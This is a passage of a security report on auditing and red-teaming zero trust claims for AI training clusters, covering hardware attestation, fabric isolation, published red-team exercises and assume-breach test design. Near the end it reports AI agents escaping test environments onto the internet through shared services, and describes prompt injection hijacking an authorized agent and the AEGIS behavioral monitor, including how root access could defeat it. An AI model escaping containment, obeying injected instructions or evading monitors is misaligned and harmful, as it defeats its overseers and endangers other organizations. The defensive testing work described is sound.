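Excluding physical attacks is much harder to justify for one of the uses that NVIDIA recommends. In the same documentation that excludes them, NVIDIA proposes placing proprietary models in customers' own data centers and promises "absolute IP protection from the host". There, the people whom the model's owner distrusts have physical access to the servers. They could install a $1,000 device over a weekend, and a frontier model is worth far more than that.

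The proposed remedies mostly bring back trust in a place or an organization. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a processor is in a secure location, or accepting only processors from an approved list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization endorse its own machines. *WireTap* advises against letting anyone join a system as a trusted node. These measures are sensible, but they make customers rely again on whoever owns the building, which confidential computing was meant to reduce.

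Guards and locked doors don't stop attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responded to research from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google, which found that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine by watching resources that both use, such as the processor's cache. Intel says that software inside the virtual machine can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such side channels, so whoever writes the application must defend against them.

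### Astra: moving control of the fabric off the host

NVIDIA has a separate product, BlueField Astra, for the network that its confidential design leaves out. It announced Astra in January 2026 for Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized AI system. Astra is for operators who rent out bare-metal machines, where the customer gets the whole machine and usually has root on it. Traditionally, software on the host configures the back-end network cards. A customer with root may be able to change that software and thereby change the rules that separate customers.

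Astra takes this control away from the host. Each back-end card has a dedicated connection to the machine's BlueField-4 DPU. The operator sends network rules to the DPU through a separate management port, and the DPU loads them into the cards, which apply them in hardware. The customer's programs can still move data through the cards, but NVIDIA says those programs cannot access the management functions.

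In NIST's vocabulary, the DPU acts as a policy administrator and the back-end cards are enforcement points. NVIDIA divides the work this way because the DPU would become a bottleneck if all the back-end traffic had to pass through it. Each compute tray, roughly one server in the rack, has 7.2 terabits per second of network bandwidth. The DPU's own connection provides 0.8 of that, and the back-end cards provide the other 6.4, or 89 percent. An auditor should therefore examine the rules in the cards as well as the settings on the DPU.

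NVIDIA says that with Astra, "for the first time", the DPU "controls all network I/O" of a compute node, which implies that earlier DPUs did not. An older BlueField card may have managed only the front-end network, so a claim that it made a whole cluster zero trust needs separate evidence for the fabric. That evidence may exist, since switches can enforce InfiniBand partitions or Slingshot labels without a DPU. An operator that rents out virtual machines instead of bare metal also keeps control of the host software.

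The "zero trust" label was in use before Astra. An NVIDIA deployment guide for BlueField-3, the previous generation, includes "Zero Trust" in its list of abbreviations. The network software company Netris says it sets BlueField cards to "zero-trust mode", which restricts administrative access from the host. This setting is valuable because it stops an attacker with root on the node from reconfiguring the card, but it doesn't determine how much of the node's traffic passes through the card.

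Having a BlueField-4 doesn't prove that a system has Astra, because the NVIDIA datasheet limits Astra to "select" Rubin platforms. Buyers should also ask about NVLink, the separate connection between GPUs within a rack, because NVIDIA's descriptions of Astra cover only the front-end and back-end networks. If two customers share a rack, something other than Astra must keep them apart on NVLink.

Moving control to the DPU improves security on bare-metal clusters because it addresses an attacker who already has root on a node. But NVIDIA's posts don't report any trial in which such an attacker tried to get around the rules, so for an audit they count only as statements.

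### Separate tenants and separate jobs

Astra's rules separate tenants, which usually means paying customers. If the four projects on the example cluster belong to one company, the operator may treat them as a single tenant and let all 1,024 nodes connect to each other. Making each project a tenant would help, but it would not separate the jobs within a project. Suppose one of project A's jobs trains its secret model and another tries out code that a researcher downloaded that morning. Under tenant isolation, the downloaded code may connect to the nodes training the model.

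Rules that follow each job would separate two jobs on the same tenant's network. The network cards could probably apply such rules, but NVIDIA describes a policy that the operator sets centrally for each tenant's private network. The operator should be able to say whether the scheduler updates the rules on the cards, and how quickly.

Another NVIDIA product, DOCA Vault, comes closer to checks between jobs, though only for files. The DPU presents networked storage to the host as a local drive, so file requests pass through the DPU. Vault then checks which process made the request, which file it is for, and whether it is to open, read or write that file. This would be full per-request enforcement, since a training job could read its own data while another program on the same node could not.

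Vault's weak point may be how it identifies processes. It relies on DOCA Argus, monitoring software that reads the host's memory. NVIDIA says Vault continues to enforce its policy even if an attacker compromises the host's operating system. That may well be true, but an attacker with root can change the host's memory and might be able to make a malicious process look like an approved one. Argus compares programs with known fingerprints and watches for unusual behavior, which should make this harder. A tester with root on a node could try to disguise a process this way to see how well those checks work.

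Vault may also be hard to combine with confidential computing, which is meant to stop anything outside the virtual machine from reading its memory. An operator who claims to have both should show them running together.

### What to request from the operator

An auditor can ask for the following:

1. *Fresh evidence.* The auditor supplies a random number and checks that it comes back in the signed result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a field for it. The operator should also explain what ties the CPU evidence and the GPU evidence to the same machine, since the TEE.fail researchers borrowed a GPU attestation from another computer.
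2. *The reference values and their history.* The history should show who added each value and who approved it. The auditor can compare the GPU values with NVIDIA's public ones.
3. *The release policy in force.* The auditor needs the actual rules, the names of those who can change them, and the location of the key service.
4. *A successful release, then a refused one.* An approved virtual machine first obtains a harmless test key. The operator then makes one deliberate change at a time, such as altering the software image, turning off the GPU's protected mode or letting a certificate expire. NVIDIA's configuration template says that all such tests "must fail closed", meaning that no key comes out.
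5. *An attempt by the operator to approve itself.* One of the operator's administrators tries to register a reference value for altered software without anyone else's consent. If this works and the altered software gets the test key, the model's owner is still trusting the operator.
6. *The processor model and the people who can touch it.* Published attacks apply to particular processors, and the physical ones need access to the machine.
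7. *The rules in the network cards.* According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, its ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 cards and BlueField-3 support attestation. This can confirm a card's firmware but not its current rules, so the auditor still needs the usual exports and live trial for the fabric, this time between two jobs of the same tenant.

The successful release in the fourth request is essential because an operator could produce a denial on an ordinary laptop. For example, NVIDIA's tutorial for setting up a test key service correctly ends with the message "Access denied by policy" because the machine has no protected hardware.

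## What red-team tests have found

A red team attacks a system, with the owner's permission, to find out what an intruder could do, which documents, settings and attestation records may not show. In a purple team, attackers and defenders work together and share what they learn, so repairs come sooner but the exercise is less like a real attack. Most published tests of either kind were on office networks and cloud services, which only partly resemble an AI cluster.

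### The Navy's office cloud

Flank Speed, the US Navy's cloud service for office work, probably has the most favorable published result. It runs on Microsoft Azure and Microsoft 365 and has more than 560,000 users. According to PEO Digital, the Navy program office behind the service, a purple team tested it in spring 2024 against all 152 of the Defense Department's zero trust activities. After two months of preparation and a month of testing, Flank Speed met all 91 target-level activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones.

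The Navy's Flank Speed was far ahead of the rest of the Defense Department. By February 2025, the department's 58 components had together completed 14 percent of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. The Navy had an advantage because it built Flank Speed from scratch in 2021 and could design it for zero trust. Many AI clusters are also new, so their operators have the same opportunity.

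The test was not fully independent, because half of the participants had a direct stake in the score. *Department of the Navy's Flank Speed service sets new standard* (Turner, 2024) names ten participants. They include PEO Digital and Fleet Cyber Command, which designed the service together, the commands that operate and defend it, and Microsoft, which supplies the software. Two Army organizations and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, also took part.

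That is normal for a purple team, and it can help because Microsoft's engineers know the product better than any outsider and can point attackers to its weak spots. Whether they did so is not public, because neither PEO Digital nor Turner says who attacked, what they tried or which attempts failed. They also don't name the one advanced activity that Flank Speed missed.

They also don't explain what happened during the two months of preparation. The defenders already had some idea of what to expect, because a purple team had tested Flank Speed against the 91 target-level activities in summer 2023. A high score under these conditions shows how well the system performs when its staff are ready, but a real attacker can choose a time when they may not be, such as a holiday weekend.

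The testers combined attacks with "service demonstrations", in which staff presumably showed that a feature works. A demonstration is weaker evidence than a failed attack, and the published score doesn't show how many of the 152 activities the testers attacked and how many they only saw demonstrated.

The public evidence indicates that a large cloud service can meet nearly all of the Pentagon's zero trust criteria when the examiners include outside attackers. This is much better evidence than a checklist the operator filled in alone. It doesn't fully support the claim by Randy Resnick of the Pentagon's zero trust office that the result showed zero trust defenses "work very effectively" against the latest attacks.

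The main limitation of this assessment for judging an AI cluster is that Flank Speed is a different kind of system. Its users mostly open mail and documents, and strict checks on logins and laptops cover much of what they do. The assessment also included an application development environment and servers at remote sites, but the Navy describes nothing like a back-end fabric or a job that runs unattended on 512 GPUs for three weeks. Even if the example cluster's operator used an equally secure office cloud, a buyer would still not know whether project B can read project A's checkpoint.

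### How the Defense Department wants to test

The Pentagon's zero trust office has been turning such tests into a repeatable process. AFCEA's *DoD Implements Zero Trust With Comprehensive Evaluation* reports Resnick's description of it at a conference. A supplier first answers 220 to 250 self-assessment questions about the design, its components and the activities it is supposed to meet. NSA-approved purple teams then attack the system. If it withstands the attacks, the results go into the department's ordinary procedure for authorizing a system to operate.

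The attack stage has to include routes that the supplier didn't list, because the team that forgot the back-end fabric when it graded its networks could answer 250 questions honestly and forget it again. Resnick argued that nobody can really game the questionnaire, because a supplier would have to lie on many of the questions to skew the result. He may be right about lying, but his argument doesn't cover honest omissions.

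He also criticized running a single red-team attack on a product. "I want three weeks or a month on station", he said. A longer test gives the red team time to study a failed attempt and try another route, as a real intruder could. On a cluster, it is also more likely to overlap with events that change the access rules, such as one job ending and another taking over its nodes.

The 16th Air Force, the service's cyber command, describes how a zero trust purple team works day to day. The teams stay in constant contact. When they find a problem, they help fix it and immediately repeat the test to confirm the fix. This is a good way to improve a system, but it makes the score harder to interpret. A cluster that failed 20 trials on the first day and passed them all by the last could be reported as having a perfect result. The final result matters most for those 20 problems, but the first-day failures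 are better evidence of how many similar problems the testers didn't find, so a buyer should ask for both figures.

The department doesn't have enough people to do this everywhere. In January 2026, it asked companies how AI could help purple teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to use AI, automation for zero trust assessments* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the questions covered finding and ranking possible attack routes, simulating realistic attacks and judging how well the defenders' alerts work. Intelligence Community News' *WHS releases zero trust and AI RFI* states that the request was market research, not an offer to buy anything.

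In a separate request, listed on the contract-tracking site HigherGov, the department asked for tools that imitate attackers on unclassified and secret networks and check the results against the target-level outcomes. The tools should also monitor for configuration drift, the gradual departure of settings from the approved ones. The department wanted them ready for use by the end of March 2026.

Automation suits some of this work well. Software could test the connections between all 523,776 pairs of nodes on the example cluster each night, which no human team would do. But a tool built for office networks may be unable to open an RDMA connection, in which case its report would not cover the fabric. A clean report from an automated test therefore needs to list the routes the test tried.

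Attackers have also automated their work. CISA's bulletin *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (December 1, 2026) reported numerous incidents in the United States involving tools that use language models to carry out stages of an attack. CISA found that the tools rely on familiar techniques and weaknesses but let attackers work faster and on more targets. Defenders should probably no longer assume that an intruder will need days to explore a cluster.

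### CISA's tests of two organizations

On August 25, 2026, CISA published advisory AA26-237A, a rare public account of its red team's work. The team had attacked two unnamed volunteers, a government organization and a water utility, at the same time and with nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

At the government organization, the red team sent phishing emails from an internal address and took over four workstations. Security software raised alerts, but nobody acted on them. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the attackers could read the security staff's email and saw the alerts arriving there. The alerts were lost among thousands of false alarms. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the organization had several security operations centers (teams that watch for intrusions)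 whose staff didn't communicate with one another.

At the water utility, three employees clicked on malicious links. The utility's security staff isolated their workstations in about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, and the red team lost its access.

CISA then switched to an assume-breach test, in which the utility's IT staff gave the red team access to a machine inside its network. From there, the red team gained full control of the utility's Windows domain, which manages its accounts and computers, and reached its cloud services. But the defenders stopped it again at a relay machine on the way to the industrial control network.

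The red team fully compromised both organizations, but the utility's defenders had already shut the attackers out once before its staff let them back in. The later result is still fair, because sooner or later an employee will click on a malicious link and the alert won't reach the right person. The assume-breach test shows what happens next. It is the more useful half of the exercise for judging zero trust because it tests whether internal systems reject the requests they should, and too many of the utility's systems didn't.

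The comparison also shows that a security team's speed is weak evidence of strict access rules. WaterISAC credits the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looks like and giving its defenders the authority to act. Both are strengths, but neither reduces what a stolen account is allowed to do. One of the utility's applications had such broad permissions that the red team could use it from the public internet to retrieve every user's email.

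According to eWEEK's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the weaknesses were in settings, credentials and permissions, which security teams can audit directly. The red team did not need an unknown software flaw. A careful configuration review might have found many of the weaknesses at much lower cost, but the red team also proved that they could be combined into a route from one workstation to the whole organization.

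The advisory shows what an assume-breach test can uncover in an organization with clearly competent defenders. It is not evidence that zero trust fails, because the organizations are anonymous and outsiders cannot tell whether either called itself zero trust.

### Why checks on programs matter more in a cluster

Both organizations lacked Conditional Access for workload identities. Conditional Access is a Microsoft feature that lets an organization attach conditions to a login, so a correct credential from an unusual place may not be enough. Many organizations use it for employees. The version for workload identities restricts the accounts that programs use, based on location or risk. CISA's red team has not seen an organization use that version in any of its assessments, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026).

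Professional attackers have never encountered this control, so it is probably uncommon. However, it is one company's feature, and an organization can restrict its programs in other ways. CISA also hasn't assessed a random sample.

In an office, people account for much of the activity, so checking them carefully covers much of it. On the example cluster, project A's researcher logs in once to start the training job, and then 512 processes run for three weeks alongside the scheduler, monitoring tools and data-copying programs. The multi-factor login covers only one of more than 500 actors, and the rest present whatever credentials their software holds.

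Suppose an attacker copies the credential that project A's job uses to write checkpoints. If the storage servers check nothing else, the credential works from any node until it expires. With a conditional rule, the servers could accept it only from the 64 nodes that the scheduler assigned to the job, and only while the job is running. The credential would then not work from a project B node.

The rule wouldn't stop an attacker who already controls one of the 64 nodes, because a request from that node meets every condition. The remaining protection is to limit what the credential permits. A job that writes new checkpoints may not need to read last month's, and a program that monitors disk space doesn't need to open files at all. The equivalent of the utility's overprivileged email application would be a monitoring account that can read all four projects' storage.

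Credentials that never expire make the problem worse. The government organization had permanent keys to its Amazon cloud account, and the red team used them to reach one of its sensitive business systems.

Both organizations also lacked a mature procedure for canceling stolen access tokens, the temporary passes that a cloud service issues after a login. An attacker could therefore keep cloud access even after the organization had cleaned up the machine where the token was stolen. Three weeks later, CISA and NIST issued final guidance on protecting such tokens (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*).

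Detection times that are excellent for an office can be too slow for a cluster. The utility's fastest response took two minutes, while a thief could copy project A's checkpoint over a 400-gigabit link in 20 seconds. An actual thief would probably have a slower connection out of the building, but a defense that begins with an alert would still need luck to stop the copy in time.

### An earlier test that nobody noticed

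CISA's SILENTSHIELD test of a large federal agency is an older example of the same pattern. Starting in early 2023, the red team imitated a foreign government's hackers for about five months without notifying the defenders, then worked with the agency's staff for three months. According to CISA's 2024 report, the defenders didn't detect the red team at any point in the first phase. The agency's tools didn't flag the traffic as unusual even when a bug in the red team's software sent 8 GB through the network in one afternoon.

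Two details apply directly to clusters. In one part of the network, file servers accepted whatever user and group numbers the red team supplied, so the team could open every file and folder. The same weakness would let someone with root on a project B node read project A's checkpoint. The agency also had an identity management system that blocked several common ways of abusing credentials, but the red team used powerful accounts that were not enrolled in it, a gap that a high coverage figure might have hidden.

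The boundary between the agency's Solaris servers and its Windows network slowed the team down. The team took over the Solaris servers completely but couldn't move from there to the Windows network because it had no valid Windows credentials. It got into Windows separately, through a phishing email.

### Cloud One's label and its reported breach

The public usually learns much less about a real intrusion than about an exercise, even though the intrusion can seem like better evidence. In September 2024, Air Force Materiel Command described Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, as "pre-enabled to meet defense security requirements and zero-trust compliance". In November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into it.

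*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, relies on five anonymous sources. Two of them said the Air Force had discovered the intrusion within the past month or so, during an upgrade. The discovery led to a pause in moving office applications to the platform and blocked updates to applications already on it. Some users lost their administrator rights. Only one source described how the intruders reached the control plane.

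Reuters couldn't establish who the hackers were, how far they got, which vulnerability they used or whether they stole anything. The Air Force declined to discuss the security of specific systems.

A day later, the Associated Press published a calmer account, which ABC News ran as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). Its one anonymous source dated the intrusion to early 2026, called it a minor nuisance, and said that it had not affected classified or mission-critical systems and that the Pentagon had dealt with the threat. Both accounts could be accurate, in which case the intruders may have been inside for months before anyone noticed, though that is not in either report.

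The Cloud One breach can't be counted as a failed test of zero trust, because its cause is unconfirmed and there is no public record of which zero trust controls were in place or whether any of them kept the intruders from something they wanted. Experts who spoke to Bernstein took the breach as a sign that zero trust needs continual updating and is never finished, which would be sensible advice even if the breach had never happened.

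The claim of "zero-trust compliance" doesn't specify an attacker, a resource or a component that refuses access, so no breach could contradict it. Cloud One's leaders made a more specific claim in 2023, a "100% success rate" against attempts to get in. That figure could include only the attempts they knew about, and SILENTSHIELD shows that an attempt can go unnoticed for months.

### Outside tests of AI platforms

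Security researchers have tested conditions closer to those of an AI cluster by signing up as customers of AI platforms and trying to access other customers' data or systems. The cloud security company Wiz published three such investigations in 2024.

At Hugging Face, a site where people share and run AI models, the researchers uploaded a model that ran their own code when the platform loaded it. They could then obtain the identity of the underlying server, which might have given them access to other customers' models. At Replicate, another service for running models, they found that their model could interfere with a request queue shared by many customers. This could have let them see or change other customers' requests and the responses to them.

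The third investigation examined SAP AI Core, SAP's service for training and running AI models. It is the most relevant of the three because the researchers started with an ordinary customer's permission to run a training job. A network proxy was supposed to keep the job away from SAP's internal systems. Once the researchers got around it, they found customers' training data in file storage that required no login from anyone who could reach it over the network. They eventually gained administrator rights over the Kubernetes cluster.

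SAP's proxy acted as a perimeter around each job, and the systems outside it trusted any traffic that got through. If the storage had required the right customer's credential, the researchers would have gained much less by getting past the proxy.

All three companies fixed the problems before Wiz published them, so the findings don't describe the platforms today. The researchers showed what was possible without taking other customers' data. Three investigations by one company also don't show how common such flaws are, because companies that find nothing rarely write about it.

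Wiz then found flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which most AI clouds use to give containers access to a machine's GPUs. In September 2024, NVIDIA fixed a flaw through which a malicious container could break out and take control of the machine it ran on. The fix was incomplete, so NVIDIA issued another in February 2025. In July 2025, it fixed a different flaw with a similar effect, which it rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz advised against relying on containers alone to separate customers and recommended adding a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

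Testers commonly assume that an attacker starts with root on a node, and these flaws make that assumption look realistic. Until the operator installed the July 2025 fix, a project B researcher who could run a container of their own choosing might have been able to get root. This weakens the objection an operator may raise that such a test is unfair because project B's researchers don't have root on their nodes.

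The damage from a container escape depends on how the rest of the cluster is set up. If two projects share a node, the escape immediately exposes both projects' work on that machine. If each node belongs to a single job, the attacker gains control of a machine that was already running their own job, and any further damage depends on what the storage servers and the fabric accept from it. Patching the toolkit is urgent in both cases, but only the second cluster has another check protecting other projects' models.

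### The missing test of a whole cluster

None of these tests covered a complete training cluster, with its scheduler, storage, fabric and management network all in use. It is unclear whether anyone has published one that did. Operators and governments may well have run such tests in private, and they have good reason not to release the details. A buyer who wants evidence about a whole cluster has to piece it together from tests of other systems:

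| Part of the cluster | Closest published test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Job identity and scheduler | An ordinary customer's training job gained administrator rights at SAP AI Core | Whether a job on Slurm, or on a better-configured Kubernetes cluster, could do the same |
| Shared storage | File servers accepted false user numbers in SILENTSHIELD, and storage at SAP AI Core required no login | Whether a parallel file system refuses a node that has root |
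| Back-end fabric | Laboratory attacks on RDMA connections | Whether a working cluster keeps two jobs apart |
| Management network | The water utility's defenders stopped CISA at a relay machine | Whether the network would have refused the request if no one had been watching |
| Outbound traffic | SILENTSHIELD's 8 GB in an afternoon went unnoticed | Whether a 1 TB checkpoint could leave |
| Credential revocation | Neither organization in CISA's 2026 advisory had a mature procedure for stolen tokens | How long a running job keeps its access |

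Red-team tests provide the least evidence about the cluster's network fabric. An operator who claims per-request enforcement there can't cite tests of Flank Speed or any other office system as support, and would have to test the cluster itself.

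## Planning an assume-breach test of an AI cluster

To find out whether the inside of a cluster is secure, an operator has to let testers start inside it with something an intruder could have obtained, such as a login or a machine. Every trial needs a written starting position, goal and pass criterion before the test begins. The testers can choose their own methods.

### Why the testers have to start inside

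Suppose two clusters have equally good login systems, but one also checks every job, connection and file inside, while the other checks nothing after login. Testers who start from the internet and fail to get in will write the same report about both. The report will show that the login systems kept the testers out, but it won't help a buyer tell which cluster is zero trust.

CISA's test of the water utility would have ended with such a report if the red team had stopped after the defenders first shut it out.

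An assume-breach test starts the tester with access to the cluster, which a dishonest researcher on project B has had since the first day of work. An operator might object that this skips the hardest part of the attack, but that is true only for an outsider. Tests from outside are still worth running because they show how hard it is to get in.

### Five starting positions and four goals

The testers play the part of someone on project B and try to get at project A. They use five starting positions, each of which could result from an ordinary mishap:

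- *An ordinary job.* The testers run a program of their choice under project B, as a researcher might after downloading malicious code.
- *A researcher's account.* They log in as a member of project B, as someone with a stolen laptop might.
- *One GPU node under full control.* They have root on a node that is running project B's job, as they would after breaking out of a container.
- *A service account.* They hold the credential of a program, which an intruder might have found in a script.
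- *A management host.* They control a machine from which administrators run the cluster.

Guo (2024) points out in *NIST HPC Security Working Group* that a supercomputer's access, management, computing and storage zones face different threats. The five positions cover the first three zones, and storage appears only as a target. An operator worried about a compromised storage server should add one as a sixth position.

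The testers' goals are another project's data, a checkpoint, the scheduler and an outside connection. They can pursue all four without touching anything real. Project A puts a marked test file among its training data and a dummy checkpoint next to its real ones. The testers reach the scheduler goal by starting a harmless job in project A's name. For the outside connection, they try to send a test file to a server that the operator owns but has not approved as a destination.

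The operator then writes down what should happen in each case. For a cluster that claims enforcement on the inside, the pass criteria could be:

| Starting position | Project A's data | Dummy checkpoint | Scheduler | Outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | Refusal | Refusal | Control of its own job at most | Refusal |
| Researcher's account | Refusal | Refusal | Control of the researcher's own jobs only | Refusal |
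| GPU node under full control | Refusal by the storage servers | Refusal by the storage servers | No control of jobs on other nodes | Refusal by equipment outside the node |
| Service account | Refusal | Refusal | Only what the program needs, such as reading the job list | Refusal |
| Management host | Operator states the expected result | Operator states the expected result | Operator states the expected result | Refusal |

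The trials run from a GPU node that the testers fully control are the most useful for exposing a perimeter defense relabeled as zero trust. Someone with root can change anything on the node, so a refusal counts only if it is enforced outside the node.

The operator should choose the service account with the broadest permissions, because an attacker would. A program that backs up all four projects may need to read all their files. In that case, the operator can't expect those reads to be refused and should list the account as an exception.

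The management host needs different treatment because whoever controls it can usually grant themselves access to everything else. It is more useful to test whether a single administrator can do the damage alone, and how soon anyone notices, than to require a refusal every time. Nearly every cluster would fail that requirement, so testers would learn little. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that CISA wants organizations to protect the systems that manage their computers as strictly as the servers that control their accounts. On a cluster, this would apply to the scheduler and the management hosts.

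The testers should also record who or what stopped them. At the water utility, CISA's red team got stuck on a relay machine because it had no outbound internet access and the team's software couldn't run. Security staff then isolated the machine. The lack of internet access worked as a control without anyone watching, but the route to the machine was open. A trial can end with the system blocking the testers, staff catching them after they get in, or nobody noticing the intrusion. Only the first outcome supports a claim of enforcement, although a quick catch is still to the defenders' credit.

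### How far one compromised node reaches

On the example cluster, an attacker who compromises one node can reach the other 1,023 nodes and all four projects if there are no checks inside the cluster. If the node's access is limited to its job, the attacker can reach 63 nodes and one project, which reduces the blast radius by 94 percent, counted in nodes.

The testers should count the nodes they could connect to separately from the nodes they took over, because being able to connect to a node doesn't mean controlling it. They should also list what those nodes hold, since 63 nodes with a secret model on them may matter more than 960 without one.

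Indirect routes can undo the improvement. Suppose all nodes report to one monitoring server that can log in to every one of them. If the testers take over that server, the blast radius goes from 63 nodes back to 1,023. They therefore have to repeat the count from each machine they take over until they find no new ones.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments onto the internet and into other organizations' systems. In its technical report on its own incident, OpenAI explains that the agents had no direct internet access but could reach and exploit shared services that led outside. So a test of the outside connection has to include routes through package servers, proxies and any other service that a job can use.

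OpenAI is now redesigning its research clusters on the assumption that an attacker may control a workload, a service or a compute node. These are close to three of the five starting positions. It wants "minimal, if any, paths outward" even if an entire cluster is compromised. This is a stated aim, not a test result, but it is specific enough for a tester to try to disprove.

### How fast the operator has to react

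When a request gets through, the damage depends on three times:

- *Time to detect* runs from the testers' first forbidden action until someone recognizes an intrusion. An alert that nobody reads doesn't stop the clock.
- *Time to contain* runs from that moment until the testers can reach nothing new and no more data leaves.
- *Revocation time* runs from the order to cancel a credential until every part of the cluster refuses it. The testers should try the credential everywhere and report the longest time.

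At 100 MB per second, a thief needs about 2 hours 47 minutes to copy out a 1 TB checkpoint. If staff notice the copying and revoke the thief's credential within 15 minutes of the start of the transfer, and revocation stops it, the thief gets at most 90 GB. If staff take two hours to notice and another 15 minutes to revoke the credential, the thief gets 810 GB.

Revoking a credential may not stop a transfer that has already started, because some systems check the credential only when a program opens a file. The testers should therefore start copying the dummy checkpoint, ask for the revocation, and record whether and when the data stops moving.

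The calculation also assumes that something holds the thief to 100 MB per second:

| Outgoing speed | Time for 1 TB to leave | Loss after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MB/s for the whole cluster | 2 hours 47 minutes | 90 GB |
| 100 MB/s for each of 64 nodes | 2 minutes 36 seconds | Everything |
| One unrestricted 400-gigabit link | 20 seconds | Everything |

On the unrestricted link, the operator would have to stop the thief in 1.8 seconds to keep the loss to 90 GB. No security team can do that, so a fast response is only worthwhile with a speed limit. The limit also has to apply to all of the project's nodes combined, since a thief who controls 64 nodes can send a piece of the file from each.

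Even 90 GB may be too much to lose. A training checkpoint usually contains extra numbers that the training software needs to resume. In a common setup, it stores about 14 bytes for each of the model's parameters, but a working copy of the model needs only 2. The model inside a 1 TB checkpoint would then be about 143 GB, and a thief could copy it out in 24 minutes. Storing the numbers less precisely would make it smaller still. The operator should therefore base the time limit on the size of a usable model rather than the full checkpoint.

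OpenAI's new procedure shows the response times a leading laboratory aims for. Software monitors what the company's models do and the reasoning they write down. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software finds something concerning, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff who can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of being paged are expected to pause the work. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, 360 GB could leave at 100 MB per second. OpenAI designed the procedure for misbehaving models rather than thieves. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

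AI tools are making attacks faster, so it seems sensible to let software block an unusual outgoing transfer at once, but to let staff decide whether to stop a training job.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the testers start from 30 randomly chosen GPU nodes and never reach a goal. If a share *p* of all the nodes offered a way through, the chance that the testers would miss every one is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 9.5 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on the share of weak nodes is therefore about 10 percent. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick estimate.)

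A result of 30 out of 30 is weaker evidence than it sounds. On 1,024 nodes, the bound allows for about 97 weak ones. A cluster with 5 percent weak nodes would pass the same test about one time in five. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take about 300 clean trials. If only one node is misconfigured, 30 random choices have a 3 percent chance of including it.

Attackers need only one neglected node, and they look for it rather than choosing at random. The testers should therefore add trials from the places that look weakest, such as nodes with old software or nodes that recently moved between projects. These trials are often the most informative, but they don't belong in the calculation because their starting points weren't random.

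The bound also applies only to the kind of starting position tested, so thirty clean trials from GPU nodes are no evidence about attacks starting from a service account. It is also limited to what this team could do in the time it had, and a better team might get through from a node that passed.

Software can try simple connections between every pair of nodes, so sampling is needed only for trials that require a skilled person.

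### An agent that already has permission

So far, the testers have been making requests that the cluster should refuse, but an AI agent can also do harm with requests that the cluster should normally allow. Suppose a project A researcher has an agent analyze some data, and an attacker has hidden instructions in one of the files, a technique called prompt injection. The agent may obey them, because language models don't reliably distinguish the data they read from the instructions they should follow.

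Li and colleagues call the result a hijacked authorized agent. It has the researcher's valid credentials, so it passes every identity and permission check. It can also send data out in the encrypted requests it normally makes to its language model. Even a cluster that enforces policy on every request could miss this attack if it gives the agent access to everything the researcher is allowed to open.

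Li and colleagues built a system called AEGIS to catch such agents by their behavior. Each agent gets a signed profile, tied to its job number in the Slurm scheduler, that lists the files the agent may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may use and how much data it may send. A person can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can derive it from a task description.

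While the agent works, a monitor on the node records its system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. Every second, the node sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also compares agents with one another, to catch one leaving data for another to pick up. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job down, cuts off its storage, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

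The researchers tested one attack from each of four classes:

- *Shared files.* The instructions are in a data file that the agent reads.
- *Shared nodes.* Another user's job leaves them in a temporary folder on the same machine.
- *Tools.* A compromised tool returns them to the agent along with its normal output.
- *Several agents.* One hijacked agent puts data in a shared place and another sends it out, so neither looks suspicious alone.

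On a single server, AEGIS detected every attack in all three trials, typically after half a second. In a separate controlled experiment, the behavioral constraints and related checks caught three of the four attacks. Adding signatures, which are patterns from known injection attacks, caught the fourth, the tool attack.

For planning, 75 percent is the safer figure because the signatures are off by default, and Li and colleagues write that attackers can disguise an attack to get past pattern matching. Both percentages describe four attacks that the researchers wrote, not the range of attacks a cluster might face. Simpler rules did much worse, and a profile that only restricted file locations caught none of the four.

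AEGIS also raised no false alarms during 42 harmless actions. By the same arithmetic as for the clean trials, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 7 percent, even if those actions were a fair sample of normal work. A system that can end a three-week training job would need a much longer trial.

In AEGIS, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker starts without root and that the node's kernel, the monitor and the scheduler are trustworthy. These assumptions fit a test that starts from an ordinary job or a researcher's account, but not one that starts from the management host or a GPU node under full control, where an attacker could tamper with the monitor. If a hijacked agent broke out of its container and gained root, AEGIS might stop working.

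The back-end fabric is another likely gap. AEGIS monitors system calls, which RDMA transfers largely avoid, so it might detect a program opening the network card but not what the program then sends.

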